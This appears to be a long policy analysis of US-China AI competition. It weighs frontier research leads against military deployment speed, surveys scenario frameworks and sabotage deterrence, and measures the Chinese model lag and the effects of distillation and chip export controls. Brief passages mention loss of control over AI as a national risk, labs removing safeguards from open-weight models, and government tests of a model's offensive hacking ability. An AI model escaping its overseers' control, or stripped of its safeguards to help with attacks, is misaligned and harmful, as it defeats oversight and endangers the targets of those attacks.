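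The best example in *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (Horowitz, 2018) is the aircraft carrier, which the British navy invented in 1918. The British were the best in the world at using battleships, and they saw the carrier mainly as a way to launch spotter planes for the battleships' guns. The American and Japanese navies, which had less invested in battleships, used carriers as mobile airfields that could strike on their own, and so transformed naval warfare with another country's invention. Latecomers found this hard to copy, because launching and recovering planes at sea and coordinating them with other ships is difficult. The Soviet Union tried for decades and failed. By 2018, China had been working on it for two decades and was only beginning to get good at it.

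For the United States, the carrier is a more worrying precedent than Tannenberg. Britain invented it and had the industry and the most experienced navy, but still fell behind in using carriers. Horowitz warned in 2018 that the United States could repeat this with AI if it took its military superiority for granted. Countries with equal access to technology can also get different results from it. Every country in mid-19th-century Europe had railroads, rifles and the telegraph at about the same time, but Prussia was the first to combine them to move armies quickly.

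His theory also implies that a military will field some uses of AI faster than others. Project Maven, the Pentagon program that used AI to analyze drone video, was comparatively easy to adopt because it took nothing away from any powerful group of officers. Replacing a few expensive crewed aircraft with large numbers of cheap autonomous ones would be much harder in an air force that fighter pilots dominate. If he is right, militaries will be slowest to adopt the uses of AI that would change war the most.

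Horowitz and Ding disagree about how quickly a leader's advantage fades. Horowitz wrote that if civilian companies drive AI and military uses stay close to civilian ones, the technology could spread quickly to many militaries and narrow the gaps between them. If computing costs or specialized military research limit access to the best systems, he wrote, few militaries will have them. His article dealt with narrow AI, but the same questions arise for general models. Ding and Dafoe reply that acquiring a technology isn't the same as adopting it, so the gaps may persist or grow. The two views are largely compatible, because Horowitz also holds that cheap access solves only the financial half of the problem. If both countries' militaries can get models close to the frontier, organization accounts for more of the difference between them.

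They also disagree about which country benefits if deployment matters more. In an interview for ChinaTalk's *AGI and the Future of Warfare*, Horowitz worried that American companies would make the breakthroughs while old budgeting systems and bureaucracy held back the government, and that China might make them later but adopt them faster. Ding thinks China has a "diffusion deficit," meaning that it is much better at inventing technology than at spreading it.

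### Ding's reply to Anthropic

In May 2026, Ding used these arguments to reply to Anthropic's paper on the rivalry with China, which the company had published two weeks earlier. His reply, in ChinAI, lists seven assumptions he considers unfounded, four of which concern military power.

Ding first questions Anthropic's timeline. Anthropic expects the next two years to be decisive because it expects transformative AI by 2028. Ding jokes that such AI is always two years away, pointing out that in January 2025 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, expected AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything in 2026 or 2027. But frontier models have improved faster since late 2024 than before, and a forecast that slips by a year or two is weak evidence that such AI is far off.

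His more serious point is that AI's arrival and its effect on national power come at different times. If the effect takes ten years or more, the drawbacks of chip export controls have time to build up, above all the incentive they give China to develop its own advanced chip industry. The controls would then help the United States less than Anthropic assumes.

Ding also disputes the claim that a government can field new military abilities "in weeks, not years." His book found long delays for more than ten general-purpose technologies. Anthropic relies on talk of AI in Ukraine's drones, which he regards as overhyped. He also cites an OpenAI experiment in which three engineers built a software product without writing any of the code by hand. For a while they spent every Friday cleaning up poor AI output. Their main job became designing the environment in which AI agents worked, setting the agents'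 incentives and building feedback loops to monitor them. Ding argues that if three people at a company that makes the models had to reorganize their work this much, a whole military will need a long time to do the same.

He also rejects the idea that China would win on adoption if its models were as good as American ones. He thinks the American military probably leads the world in using private companies to adopt cloud computing. In a forthcoming paper, he finds that China is well behind the United States in sharing technology, facilities and personnel efficiently between its military and its industry. This responds to Anthropic's fears about China, but it doesn't show that research matters less, because if the United States is ahead in both research and adoption, it has the advantage whichever matters more.

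Anthropic warned that if a Chinese lab had built a model like Claude Mythos Preview, the Communist Party would have had first access to a system that could break into critical American infrastructure. Ding finds "some validity" in this warning, because Chinese rules on reporting software vulnerabilities might require a lab to tell the government first. But the rules are vague about who has to report and how serious a flaw has to be, and he isn't convinced that AI helps attackers more than defenders.

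### If AI can speed up its own deployment

The most important objection to Ding is that AI may spread faster than earlier technologies because it can do some of the work of putting itself to use. People had to redesign factories around the electric motor, but an AI agent can write the software that connects it to a supply database, test the result and explain it to the users. Ding's theory treats engineers as the scarce resource, and AI can supply a partial substitute for them. If AI also speeds up AI research, each generation would do this work better than the last.

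Ding acknowledges in one sentence that AI could be different if recursive self-improvement (AI building better AI) accelerates both capabilities and diffusion. A reader who admired the book complained in a comment that Ding was otherwise dismissive of the possibility. In the 2025 roundtable by Drezner and colleagues, reviewers Xinyue Wei and Etel Solingen ask whether AI is unique because it replaces workers so quickly that its self-replication could drive its diffusion.

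The answer depends partly on what causes the delay. Part of it is technical work, such as writing and testing software, which AI could speed up. The rest is organizational: approvals, retraining, new routines, and arguments about who is in charge. If AI makes the technical work *s* times faster and leaves the rest alone, then:

$$\text{new fielding delay} = \frac{\text{technical work}}{s} + \text{organizational change}$$

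In the first section's example, Country A leads in research and fields models in 24 months, while Country B trails by 8 months and fields them in 12. Suppose AI makes technical work ten times faster in both countries.

| Technical share of each delay | Age of the AI in A's units | Age of the AI in B's units | Who is ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any share, no speed-up | 24 months | 20 months | B by 4 months |
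| A quarter | 18.6 months | 17.3 months | B by 1.3 months |
| Half | 13.2 months | 14.6 months | A by 1.4 months |

A faster process helps the research leader because it shrinks the difference between the two fielding delays without changing the research lead. In this example, A overtakes B if technical work makes up more than about 37% of the delay. If the speed-up also lengthened A's research lead, a smaller share would be enough.

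The evidence on that share is thin, but the cases in this section mostly point to organization. In OpenAI's experiment, AI wrote all the code, and the engineers' remaining work was largely supervision and reorganization. The US Navy's trouble with radio was also organizational, since the equipment was available in 1899 but senior officers resisted it.

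## The view that the answer depends on how AI develops

Both sides rely on forecasts. The case for research assumes that AI will keep improving rapidly and that a rival can't easily copy the best models. The case for deployment assumes that armed forces will absorb AI slowly, however good it gets. A third group of analysts doubts that anyone knows enough yet to choose between these forecasts, and wants policy to allow for both. *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Sullivan and Feldman, 2026), an essay in Foreign Affairs, gives the fullest version of this view. Jake Sullivan was President Biden's national security adviser, and Tal Feldman used to build AI systems for the US government.

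### Eight possible worlds

Sullivan and Feldman ask three questions and allow two answers to each, which makes eight possible worlds:

- Does AI progress lead to superintelligence? If not, they expect "bounded and jagged" AI, which stops improving for a long period and is excellent at some things, such as mathematics and coding, but weak at others, such as judgment.
- Is it easy to catch up? A rival might copy a breakthrough through espionage, distillation or clever training on older chips. Catching up is hard if the best AI depends on hardware, data and skilled people that a rival can't quickly reproduce.
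- Is China racing to build the best models, or is it concentrating on using existing ones and copying American advances later?

The table gives their main advice to the US government in each world.

| | China racing | China not racing |
|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence, hard to catch up | Get there first and guard the lead, perhaps with a new Manhattan Project | Keep research spending high, at a pace that lets safety work keep up |
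| Superintelligence, easy to catch up | Keep racing, and build defenses against what others will soon have | Use a brief lead to strengthen defenses, and invest in robotics and manufacturing |
| Bounded AI, hard to catch up | Sustain research, and push AI into industry and the military | Use a comfortable lead to entrench the advantage and make AI safer |
| Bounded AI, easy to catch up | Innovate at least as fast as China, and get American systems into use first | Let expected revenue guide investment, and compete on deployment |

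Further down the table, deployment matters more and research less, but research never becomes irrelevant. Even where AI is bounded and easy to copy, they want the United States to keep pace if China is racing, because China could otherwise undermine American military and intelligence advantages.

The table is less helpful on military deployment than it looks, because Sullivan and Feldman mostly use "diffusion" to mean getting other countries to use American AI instead of Chinese AI. Selling cloud services to a neutral country may be good foreign policy, but it doesn't give the American military better AI. Sullivan and Feldman explicitly call for faster adoption by the American military in only one of the eight worlds, where AI is bounded, catching up is hard and China is racing.

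Two of the eight worlds combine superintelligence with a relaxed China. These might not last long, because the authors expect China to start racing "overnight" if the United States reached superintelligence. American policy also affects the answers, since chip export controls can make catching up harder.

### Abrupt gains and who gets to use them

Pruet and colleagues consider three possible results of a country adding resources such as compute: gradual gains, abrupt gains or the "spiky" AI described in the first section. People who fear that a small lead in superintelligence would be decisive are assuming that gains would be abrupt.

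An abrupt gain in AI ability can favor the country that deploys faster, even when the other country leads in research. Country A from the first section leads by 8 months and needs 24 to field a model, while Country B needs 12. Suppose A's labs produce a dramatic new planning ability in month 0. B's labs have it in month 8 and B's units in month 20, but A's units don't get it until month 24. B's forces therefore have the ability to themselves for four months, although A invented it. Because the gain is so large, those four months are much more dangerous for A than they would be under gradual progress.

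The result changes if a small team can use the ability directly. If each country needs only a month to put a new hacking system to work, A has it working in month 1 and B in month 9, so A can exploit it alone for eight months. An abrupt gain makes it more important to be the first to *use* an ability, and the research leader isn't always first. With spiky AI, a lot therefore depends on whether a few people can use its extraordinary abilities without new equipment.

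Pruet and colleagues add that abrupt gains make a research lead more dangerous to hold. They imagine a country that is permanently behind and must decide whether to cripple its rival's AI or wait. Attacking would leave it worse off than staying behind if gains are gradual, but a preemptive attack may look like the less harmful choice if one breakthrough could give the rival a decisive advantage.

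### What the interviewed experts said

Pruet and colleagues interviewed at least 18 former officials, retired generals, laboratory directors and economists to find out what security leaders worry about. The interviewees often called adoption the decisive factor in near-term problems. Danzig used the feast comparison quoted in the first section to argue that AI's military impact depends mainly on "the assimilation process" and not on the technology. Another interviewee thought leaders lacked "visceral belief" in AI more than they lacked information about it.

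The interviews are weaker evidence than a survey. Pruet and colleagues don't report how many people stressed adoption, and one of the 18 is OpenAI's own chief economist. OpenAI also sells its models to government agencies, so it gains from adoption as well as from faith in research. Still, the emphasis on adoption is notable because some interviewees care a great deal about being first. Pat Fitch of Los Alamos, quoted earlier on getting there first, was talking about turning AI into advances such as fusion power, and described the alarming scenario as the one "where things are integrated right."

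No interviewee expressed confidence in predicting AI's future. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who ran the Pentagon's AI center, said decision-makers hear both that AI will end the human race and that it can't add four-digit numbers. The emphasis on adoption was mainly a judgment about the near term, so it could be right even if a later breakthrough made research decisive.

### Converting AGI into power

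CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026) assumes that artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as human-level performance on a wide variety of tasks, exists or is imminent. Even then, neither country would automatically become dominant. A country would have to apply AGI to specific valuable tasks, and AGI would have to be cost-effective compared with other ways of doing them. CNAS expects that attempts to turn AGI into an advantage will sometimes fail.

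CNAS thinks AGI could change the balance of power in five ways: new military capabilities, economic growth, influence over the world's information, loss of control over the AI, and political side effects. Losing control could weaken the leading country, so a country that rushes to AGI takes a risk that a more cautious follower may avoid, at least for a time.

Nuclear weapons may also limit the military advantage from a lead in AGI. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), the political scientist James Fearon argues that AGI won't let a country reliably destroy a well-prepared opponent's nuclear forces in a first strike. The attacker couldn't rehearse such a complex attack under real conditions, and the defender could use decoys, move its forces unpredictably or disconnect its systems from outside networks. A country with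 far better AI and conventional forces still couldn't safely invade a nuclear-armed rival. If Fearon is right, even superintelligence wouldn't give the United States complete dominance over China, though it could matter a great deal in a limited war at sea or in space.

Colin Kahl, the Pentagon's top policy official under Biden, objects to the idea of a single race. In *The Myth of the AI Race* (Kahl, 2026), he distinguishes between developing the best models, controlling computing infrastructure, influencing the technology other countries use, and integrating AI into robots, factories and military platforms. A lead in one doesn't automatically produce a lead in the others. He expects an "asymmetric" division in which American companies provide the most advanced AI services while Chinese companies spread slightly less advanced technology abroad and build it into machines.

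An earlier essay by Kahl and Mitre, *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think*, counted innovation and integration into national security organizations as separate races. Separating them usefully corrects the idea of a single race, but it doesn't determine which race matters most in a war. A navy with excellent models but too few drones might lose to one with adequate models and thousands of drones, or its better models might help it find and sink the ships that carry those drones.

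### When the follower can sabotage the leader

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, agree with Aschenbrenner about how powerful superintelligence would be. They write that a country with sole possession of it might be as overwhelming as the conquistadors were to the Aztecs. But they advise the United States against a crash project to get it first, because satellites could easily spot the project and China would try to stop it before it succeeded.

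Hendrycks and colleagues expect each power to sabotage any AI project that threatens to give the other a monopoly. A government might begin by spying on the developers, then tamper with training runs or hack a data center's cooling system, and in an extreme case fire missiles at the building. They call the resulting standoff "mutual assured AI malfunction," after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction.

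If the threat works, neither country can turn a research lead into dominance, and other parts of the competition matter more. The paper therefore recommends prompt military adoption as well as deterrence. Its examples are a secure supply of drones, careful use of AI in command and control, and AI for offensive hacking. The paper points out that Britain introduced the tank in the First World War, but Germany's more systematic use of tanks eclipsed it in the Second. It adds that even if a superintelligence designed a complete missile defense, how quickly the country could build it might depend on its existing industry.

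Hendrycks and colleagues thus share the research side's view of superintelligence but recommend much of what the deployment side wants. Two of the three had a commercial interest in that recommendation. Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, had founded a military drone company, and Alexandr Wang was running Scale AI, a Pentagon contractor.

Michael Mazarr, an analyst at the research organization RAND, doubts that the sabotage threat would work. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, he argues that neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. He adds that neither would have reliable enough intelligence to justify starting a war, that there is no obvious point at which to attack, and that a country that reached superintelligence before the attack could block it. If he is right, a research lead regains much of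 the value that sabotage was supposed to remove.

Mazarr nevertheless doesn't recommend a sprint for superintelligence, because he expects it to arrive through many small steps and at different times in different fields. Even where advanced AI helps a lot, people will need years to validate discoveries and manufacture products. He advises investing enough in both development and application to avoid falling decisively behind, and protecting against attacks and accidents. The acceleration in AI progress that Epoch AI has measured since late 2024 is compatible with his forecast, since faster progress can still come in small steps, but it leaves less time between them.

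In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026), also at RAND, propose a strategy that they think would help whatever course AGI takes. They want the United States to make its AI industry harder to disable and to develop ways of countering a rival's new AI-enabled weapons. The strategy doesn't aim to win the race or slow it down. Its name recalls the principle in nuclear strategy that an enemy has little reason to strike first if a country's missiles can "ride out" the attack and still retaliate.

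If a country can survive a rival's first move, coming second in research is less harmful, so a research lead is worth less to both countries. Surviving also requires deployment, because a repaired network or a new air defense protects nobody until people are using it. But a defender has to prepare for weapons that don't exist yet, and it may need near-frontier AI of its own to anticipate them.

### Choosing before anyone knows

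One objection to the conditional view is that it only shifts the disagreement to which world is most likely. Sullivan and Feldman tell policymakers to choose the world they find most likely, test each policy against it, and then hedge against the most dangerous alternatives. But Aschenbrenner and Ding would choose different worlds, and each would conclude that the policy he already favors is right.

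*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on a RAND exercise in which participants considered how the US government should respond to the development of AGI. Their advice depended on how much time they thought the government had. Those who believed AGI would give a first-mover advantage wanted a more aggressive response, which would have required bypassing the government's usual procedures.

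Governments also act on such assumptions. According to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, American policy circles came to believe that AGI was imminent, would arrive suddenly and would give the first country to have it lasting dominance. The strategy that followed was to slow China by restricting its access to chips. Sullivan, who warned against relying on a single forecast, was national security adviser at the time and so helped to run a government that, by this account, relied on one.

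The framework is more useful when it leads people to look for evidence. Sullivan and Feldman want intelligence agencies to track the pace of progress at the frontier, how quickly rivals copy new capabilities, and changes in Chinese investment. But evidence takes time to accumulate, and if a military that needs 24 months to field a model waits for proof that deployment matters before it starts to reform, the proof will come too late to help it over the following two years.

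A government can hedge by funding both research and deployment. Suppose Country A can add six months to its research lead, cut six months from its fielding delay, or do half of each. The table shows how much earlier A's forces would get new AI than B's in each case, using the same assumed lead and delays as before.

| Situation | All on research | All on fielding | Half on each |
|---|---|---|---|
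| B can't copy the extra research, normal fielding | 2 months ahead | 2 months ahead | 2 months ahead |
| B copies the extra research at once, normal fielding | 4 months behind | 2 months ahead | 1 month behind |
| B can't copy it, and both can use new AI immediately | 14 months ahead | 8 months ahead | 11 months ahead |

If A knew that B would copy the research, spending everything on fielding would leave A three months better off than splitting the money, and those months would determine which military is ahead. If A knew that both countries could use new AI immediately, spending everything on research would also leave it three months better off than splitting the money.

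Fielding looks like the safer bet in this example because A already leads in research and is slow to use the results. The conclusion would reverse if a long period of sole access were decisive. For instance, if A needed a year alone with a new hacking system to disarm B, the difference between 8 and 14 months would matter more than anything else in the table.

Some measures avoid the trade-off between research and deployment. Additional chips can train new models or run existing ones, so they are useful for both, provided that the military can get access to them in time. Faster approvals and better training for personnel need little compute. CNAS recommends balancing near-term and long-term bets on AI, and preparing to steal or reverse engineer AGI if China gets it first. Those preparations would be cheap compared with a crash program, but they would help only if catching up were possible.

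The government also doesn't pay for most frontier research. Segal, in *The AI Balance of Power*, puts private AI investment in the United States at more than $109 billion in 2024, compared with about $3.3 billion of federal spending on nondefense AI research in fiscal year 2025. Sullivan and Feldman warn that companies might invest less if rivals could easily copy their work. But as long as companies keep investing on this scale, another billion dollars of public money will probably do more for military fielding, which no company can do for the Pentagon, than for frontier research. The government influences the research lead mainly through export controls and protecting labs from theft, which require skilled officials more than large budgets.

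Uncertainty about when far more capable AI will arrive is a poor reason to delay organizational reform. Pruet and colleagues observe that much of the debate has narrowed to two years versus ten, and security institutions take longer than either to change. They worry that uncertainty has led to inaction and a "false stability."

Protection against a rival's breakthrough is much more expensive than reform. Mazarr wants the United States to disperse, conceal and harden its AI infrastructure. Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that burying large data centers would take three to five times as long as ordinary construction and raise total spending to several hundred billion dollars, leaving less money for the chips inside. They also fear that a rival would think the country building such a bunker was preparing to seek dominance, and would attack before it was finished.

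## How large the American research lead is and whether it lasts

If the United States has a research lead of six months, its forces can take up to six months longer than China's to field AI and still use newer models. Estimates published in 2026 put the American lead at anywhere from a few weeks to nine months. They differ partly because the lead changed during the year and partly because researchers measured it in different ways.

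### Measurements up to mid-2026

Epoch AI has tracked the gap since 2023. Every model at the top of its index in that period was American, and Chinese models were between four and 14 months behind, with an average of seven. By December 2025, when the comparison ends, Google's Gemini 3 Pro had a score of 154, and Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, one of the best Chinese models, had 145. At 14 points of progress a year, that gap is between seven and eight months. Individual scores are imprecise, though. Epoch's error range for Qwen3-Max is 140 to 153, almost a year of progress, so the average is more reliable than a comparison of any two models.

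The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) applies a similar statistical method to its own tests. In May 2026, CAISI (2026) estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro, the most capable Chinese model it had evaluated, was about eight months behind the American frontier. Two months later, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found that GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June, was about as capable as OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from the previous December, a lag of six months. The US government has a stake in these comparisons, but CAISI says it committed to its tests for DeepSeek V4 before seeing the results.

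Epoch AI published a lower figure in May. It found that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. Most of the leading open-weight models were Chinese, so this is a rough guide to the Chinese lag. The average gap in score was eight points, which sounds like more than four months of progress. Kimi K2.6, which the Chinese start-up Moonshot AI released in April 2026 with a score of 151.6, helps explain this. Gemini 3 Pro had passed that score by about two points five months earlier, and three days after Kimi K2.6 appeared, OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro, which scored 159.4. So Kimi K2.6 was almost eight points behind the newest model, even though its lag in time was only five months.

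### From Kimi K3 to Claude Fable 5.2

On July 16, 2026, Moonshot announced Kimi K3, and many observers concluded that the American lead was nearly gone. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that K3 beat Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at front-end coding, or building the visible parts of websites and apps. Chow (2026), in *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?*, wrote that the lead had "seemingly shrunk from months to weeks." His newspaper, the South China Morning Post, belongs to Alibaba, which had also just released a new model. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, went further and titled his report "China has caught up in frontier AI," according to Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*.

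In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the pseudonymous blogger scaling01 (2026) measured how far Chinese models lag behind American ones on two indexes, one from Epoch and one from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests and ranks models. On each index, scaling01 compared Kimi K3 with the American models just above and below it, then compared the two countries' long-run trend lines.

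| What scaling01 measured in July 2026 | Months |
|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis index, nearest American models | 1.2 to 1.6 |
| Artificial Analysis index, trend lines | 2.9 |
| Epoch's index, nearest American models | 4.4 to 5.3 |
| Epoch's index, trend lines | 6.1 |
| Epoch's index, forecast time for China to match Claude Mythos Preview after its April release | 11 |

The forecast estimates the forward-looking lag, which is the time until a Chinese model is as good as the best American model is now. The other figures measure the backward-looking lag, which is the time since American models were as good as China's best model is now. The backward-looking lag limits how new the AI in Chinese military units can be. The forward-looking lag is how long the United States has a new ability to itself, so it determines how long the country benefits from a hacking tool that is useful only until the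 other side has one like it. In July, the forward-looking lag was the longer of the two.

American companies pulled ahead again in the autumn. On Epoch's index, the top score among released models rose from about 160 in June (Claude Fable 5) to 174 in November (Claude Fable 5.2), a year's progress at the recent pace. Huxiu's *中国模型全部跌出前10，中美的AI差距又拉大了？* (2026), an article in the Chinese business press, describes a similar change on Artificial Analysis's index. Between late October and December 8, the best American score rose from 58 to 65, while the best Chinese score rose only from 46 to 47. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google held all top ten places, and the best Chinese model, MiniMax-M4, was twelfth.

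Huxiu also notes that the gap was only four points in January, but that comparison is misleading because Artificial Analysis switched to a harder index on October 27. The growth from 12 points to 18 is better evidence because both gaps were measured on the same version of the index. Ahmed (2026), in the Tom's Hardware article *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, put the possible lag in late November at up to nine months. A few months of data can't establish a trend, since both countries release models in bursts. But a lead of six to nine months is more plausible for December 2026 than one of a few weeks.

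### Why the estimates disagree

The smallest estimates of the American lead are usually given as percentages. Stanford University's 2026 AI Index put the lead at 2.7% on a leaderboard where people vote for the answer they prefer. Bloomberg Intelligence put it at 6% in June, down from 9% in May, according to *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). In October the state-owned newspaper China Daily reported a record-low gap of around 3% in *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026).

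A percentage gap depends on where a scale puts its zero. On Epoch's index, Qwen3-Max's 145 is 6% below Gemini 3 Pro's 154. Subtracting 100 from every score would widen the gap to 16% without changing either model. The gap also depends on which tests an index uses. Less than three weeks after China Daily's article, the best Chinese model was 21% below the best American one on Artificial Analysis's new index. Lewis (2026) points out in *General capability* that no measure of AI ability has equal units in the way a thermometer does, so scores alone can't show how *much* better one model is than another.

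Measuring the lead in months avoids that problem, but the result depends on how fast the frontier is moving. An eight-point gap would be 16 months at 6 points a year, the pace before reasoning models, and about seven months at the recent pace of 14 points a year. Some of the fall in China's lag since 2023 may therefore mean only that American models now gain the same number of points in less time.

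Tuning to well-known tests may explain other disagreements. V4 Pro was about as capable as two-month-old American models according to DeepSeek's own figures, but eight months behind according to CAISI's tests. On a public set of problems from the Stanford Math Tournament, V4 Pro scored 96% and GPT-5.5 scored 99%. But on PortBench, a private CAISI test in which a model rewrites software in another programming language, they scored 44% and 78%. On a set of abstract puzzles that developers can't freely download, they scored 46% and 79%. This pattern could also have arisen because several of the math tests had become so easy that every good model got nearly full marks, which hides differences in ability.

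Coding heavily influences some rankings. When Kimi K3 was released, agent tasks and short coding problems made up 58% of Artificial Analysis's index, by scaling01's count. Kimi K3 was excellent at coding, but it trailed GPT-5.2 Pro, then seven months old, on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. When Artificial Analysis revised its index, it raised the weight of tests with unpublished questions or answers from 45% to 60% and gave complex agent tasks 55%. One of the new tests measures independent research. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 63% on it, and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 13%.

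An average score can hide a weakness that matters to a military. CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tested Kimi K3's hacking ability in their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). They asked it to exploit 41 known flaws in the software that runs web code in the Chrome browser. The most serious outcome is taking control of the target by running any code the attacker chooses. The best American models achieved this for 20 flaws on average, and Kimi K3 achieved it for none. In a simulated attack on a company network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, and the best American models reached step 28.5. The simulated network had no active defenders, so these results are better evidence of how the models rank than of what any of them could do to a real opponent.

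Most comparisons also leave out models that companies haven't released. Anthropic's staff got access to a version of Claude Mythos Preview on February 24, 2026, six weeks before the company announced it. In July, scaling01 suspected that American labs were holding back stronger models because of legal uncertainty about their hacking and weapons-related abilities. The jump in scores that autumn fits this suspicion. If it is correct, Kimi K3 never came as close to the real frontier as it seemed. Chinese labs may hold models back too, though scaling01 thinks American labs do more safety testing and that this could add a month to the true gap. An unreleased model helps the American military only if the company gives the government access to it.

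### How copying shortens a lead

Distillation, or training on a stronger model's answers, is the most disputed shortcut. A lab can also use the stronger model to grade its own model's attempts. Either way, the follower avoids much of the leader's costly trial and error.

Distillation has limits as a way of catching up. A lab can't distill a model before it gets access to it, so the leader stays ahead by at least the time between training a model and releasing it. The copy also tends to learn only what the lab asked about. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain Kimi K3's poor results in hacking. That would make sense if the public versions of American models refuse hacking requests, because a lab copying their answers would collect refusals instead of working attacks.

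Nobody outside the labs knows how much distillation has contributed. Anthropic says it has traced large-scale attempts to Chinese companies, though it also wants the government to act against them. scaling01 calculates that Chinese scores on Artificial Analysis's index have risen faster than American ones since the period from August to October 2025, even though China has fewer chips. Distillation could explain this, but scaling01 also considers other explanations, including that following is easier than leading when the leader has shown what works, and that Chinese labs may have concentrated on the abilities the index rewards.

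The Trump administration has responded to China's progress with accusations of intellectual property theft and new threats, according to DW's *US-China AI rivalry heats up as Chinese models gain ground* (2026). American companies have also made their models harder to distill. If distillation was important to China's progress, those defenses should lengthen the American lead. China's slow progress in the autumn is consistent with that, but a shortage of chips would also have slowed it.

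Open-weight releases shorten a lead more directly. CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2 from a public website and ran it on its own servers. Any lab with enough chips could do the same, then train the model further or remove its safeguards. Because the best open-weight models are mostly Chinese, other Chinese labs probably gain the most in research, since they can build on one another's work. *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026) contrasts America's three leading companies with a changing group of dozens in China. A setback at one Chinese company therefore matters less than it would if the others had to start from scratch. American labs can learn from the same releases, but those already ahead have less to gain.

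### Chips and export controls

Chip limits help preserve the American lead, because a lab with fewer chips can test fewer ideas, train fewer large models and serve fewer users. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) predicted that Chinese models would probably match American ones that year, but argued that total computing capacity would remain America's real advantage. The prediction was wrong by Epoch's measure, but the argument about computing capacity has held up better.

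A December report by the Center for Technology & Statecraft, cited by Huxiu, estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic will each control computing power equivalent to 1.8 million Nvidia B300 chips by the end of 2026. That is five times as much as the main AI team at ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, and more than 36 times as much as DeepSeek.

Spending differs almost as much. Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* notes that Alibaba plans to invest more than $53 billion in AI over three years, whereas Microsoft spent about $80 billion in 2025 alone. *The Compute Coalition*, a Carnegie Endowment paper by Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026), reports that almost three-quarters of the world's advanced AI computing clusters were in the United States in May 2025. It calls the lead fragile because power supply, permits and local opposition increasingly limit how fast American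 companies can build.

Washington introduced its first controls on advanced chips in October 2022, when some experts put the American lead at three years or more, according to Chow. By early 2025 the lead had shrunk to months. Critics can cite this as evidence that the controls failed, or even that they pushed Chinese labs to become more efficient, but it isn't conclusive, because nobody knows how fast the lead would have shrunk if Chinese companies had been free to buy whatever chips they wanted.

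The controls also had gaps. *China's ByteDance gained access to over 2,000 Nvidia B200 chips* (Morales, 2026) describes how ByteDance used a Singaporean subsidiary to get computing power from a data center in Norway. Nscale, the British company that runs the center, got 73% of its 2025 revenue from the subsidiary. Two thousand chips are less than 1% of what ByteDance's AI team is thought to have, so this deal alone made little difference, but many such deals would. Anthropic warns against a Chinese victory "on the back of American compute" and wants Washington to close gaps like this one, which would benefit Anthropic commercially.

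Stricter controls could hurt the United States in the long run. CNAS (2025) warns that China's investments could eventually create a supply chain beyond American control, and that America's traditional partners may look for alternatives if they feel too dependent on the United States. Ding's objection, described earlier, is that this harm has time to build up if AI takes a decade or more to affect national power. Supporters of the controls reply that the next few years matter most. A planner who worries about a war in 2028 has more reason to favor tight controls, even if they leave China's chip industry stronger in 2036, than one who thinks AI will spread through armed forces over decades.

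The timing of the evidence slightly favors supporters of export controls. Chip shortages should hurt more as research requires more experiments and AI agents. The American lead did grow in late 2026, when Ahmed found Chinese labs under pressure from both the controls and the crackdown on distillation. But it grew mainly because American companies released much better models, which was not a result of the controls.

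### Algorithms against compute

In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published on December 4, 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote that better algorithms were the main source of growth in model capabilities in recent years. Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10²⁶ operations each, including some that advanced the frontier. Outsiders had typically overestimated how much compute Anthropic used to train them. Kaplan still called compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

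Kaplan's statement about algorithms is more credible because he knows how much compute Anthropic used and because it is inconvenient for a company that campaigns for chip controls. If computing power explained most of the progress, a country with few chips would fall behind. Algorithms are harder to contain because they can spread through published papers, employees who change jobs, and theft.

A training run of 10²⁶ operations is also within China's reach. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot used about 5.8 × 10²⁴ operations for Kimi K2.5, so the larger run would take 17 times as much. Suppose that DeepSeek has 50,000 chips and that each performs 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, a reasonable assumption for a B300 in training. Then:

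$$\frac{10^{26}}{50{,}000 \times 10^{15}} = 2\times 10^{6}\ \text{seconds} \approx 23\ \text{days}$$

DeepSeek could therefore complete such a run in 23 days if it used all of its chips for nothing else. But it couldn't run the many experiments a lab needs to decide which algorithm to use in the final run. OpenAI or Anthropic, with 36 times as many chips, could do the equivalent of 36 such runs in the same time.

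Kaplan's two statements are consistent because better algorithms produce most of the gains, and labs need compute to find them. *My picture of the present in AI* similarly attributes perhaps 60 to 80% of AI progress to algorithms, but counts compute for experiments as one of the inputs to that share. A chip shortage therefore slows a follower's own discoveries more than its ability to use those of others. That may be why Chinese labs could come close to the frontier in July without passing it, and why limiting both copying and chips should work better than limiting either alone.

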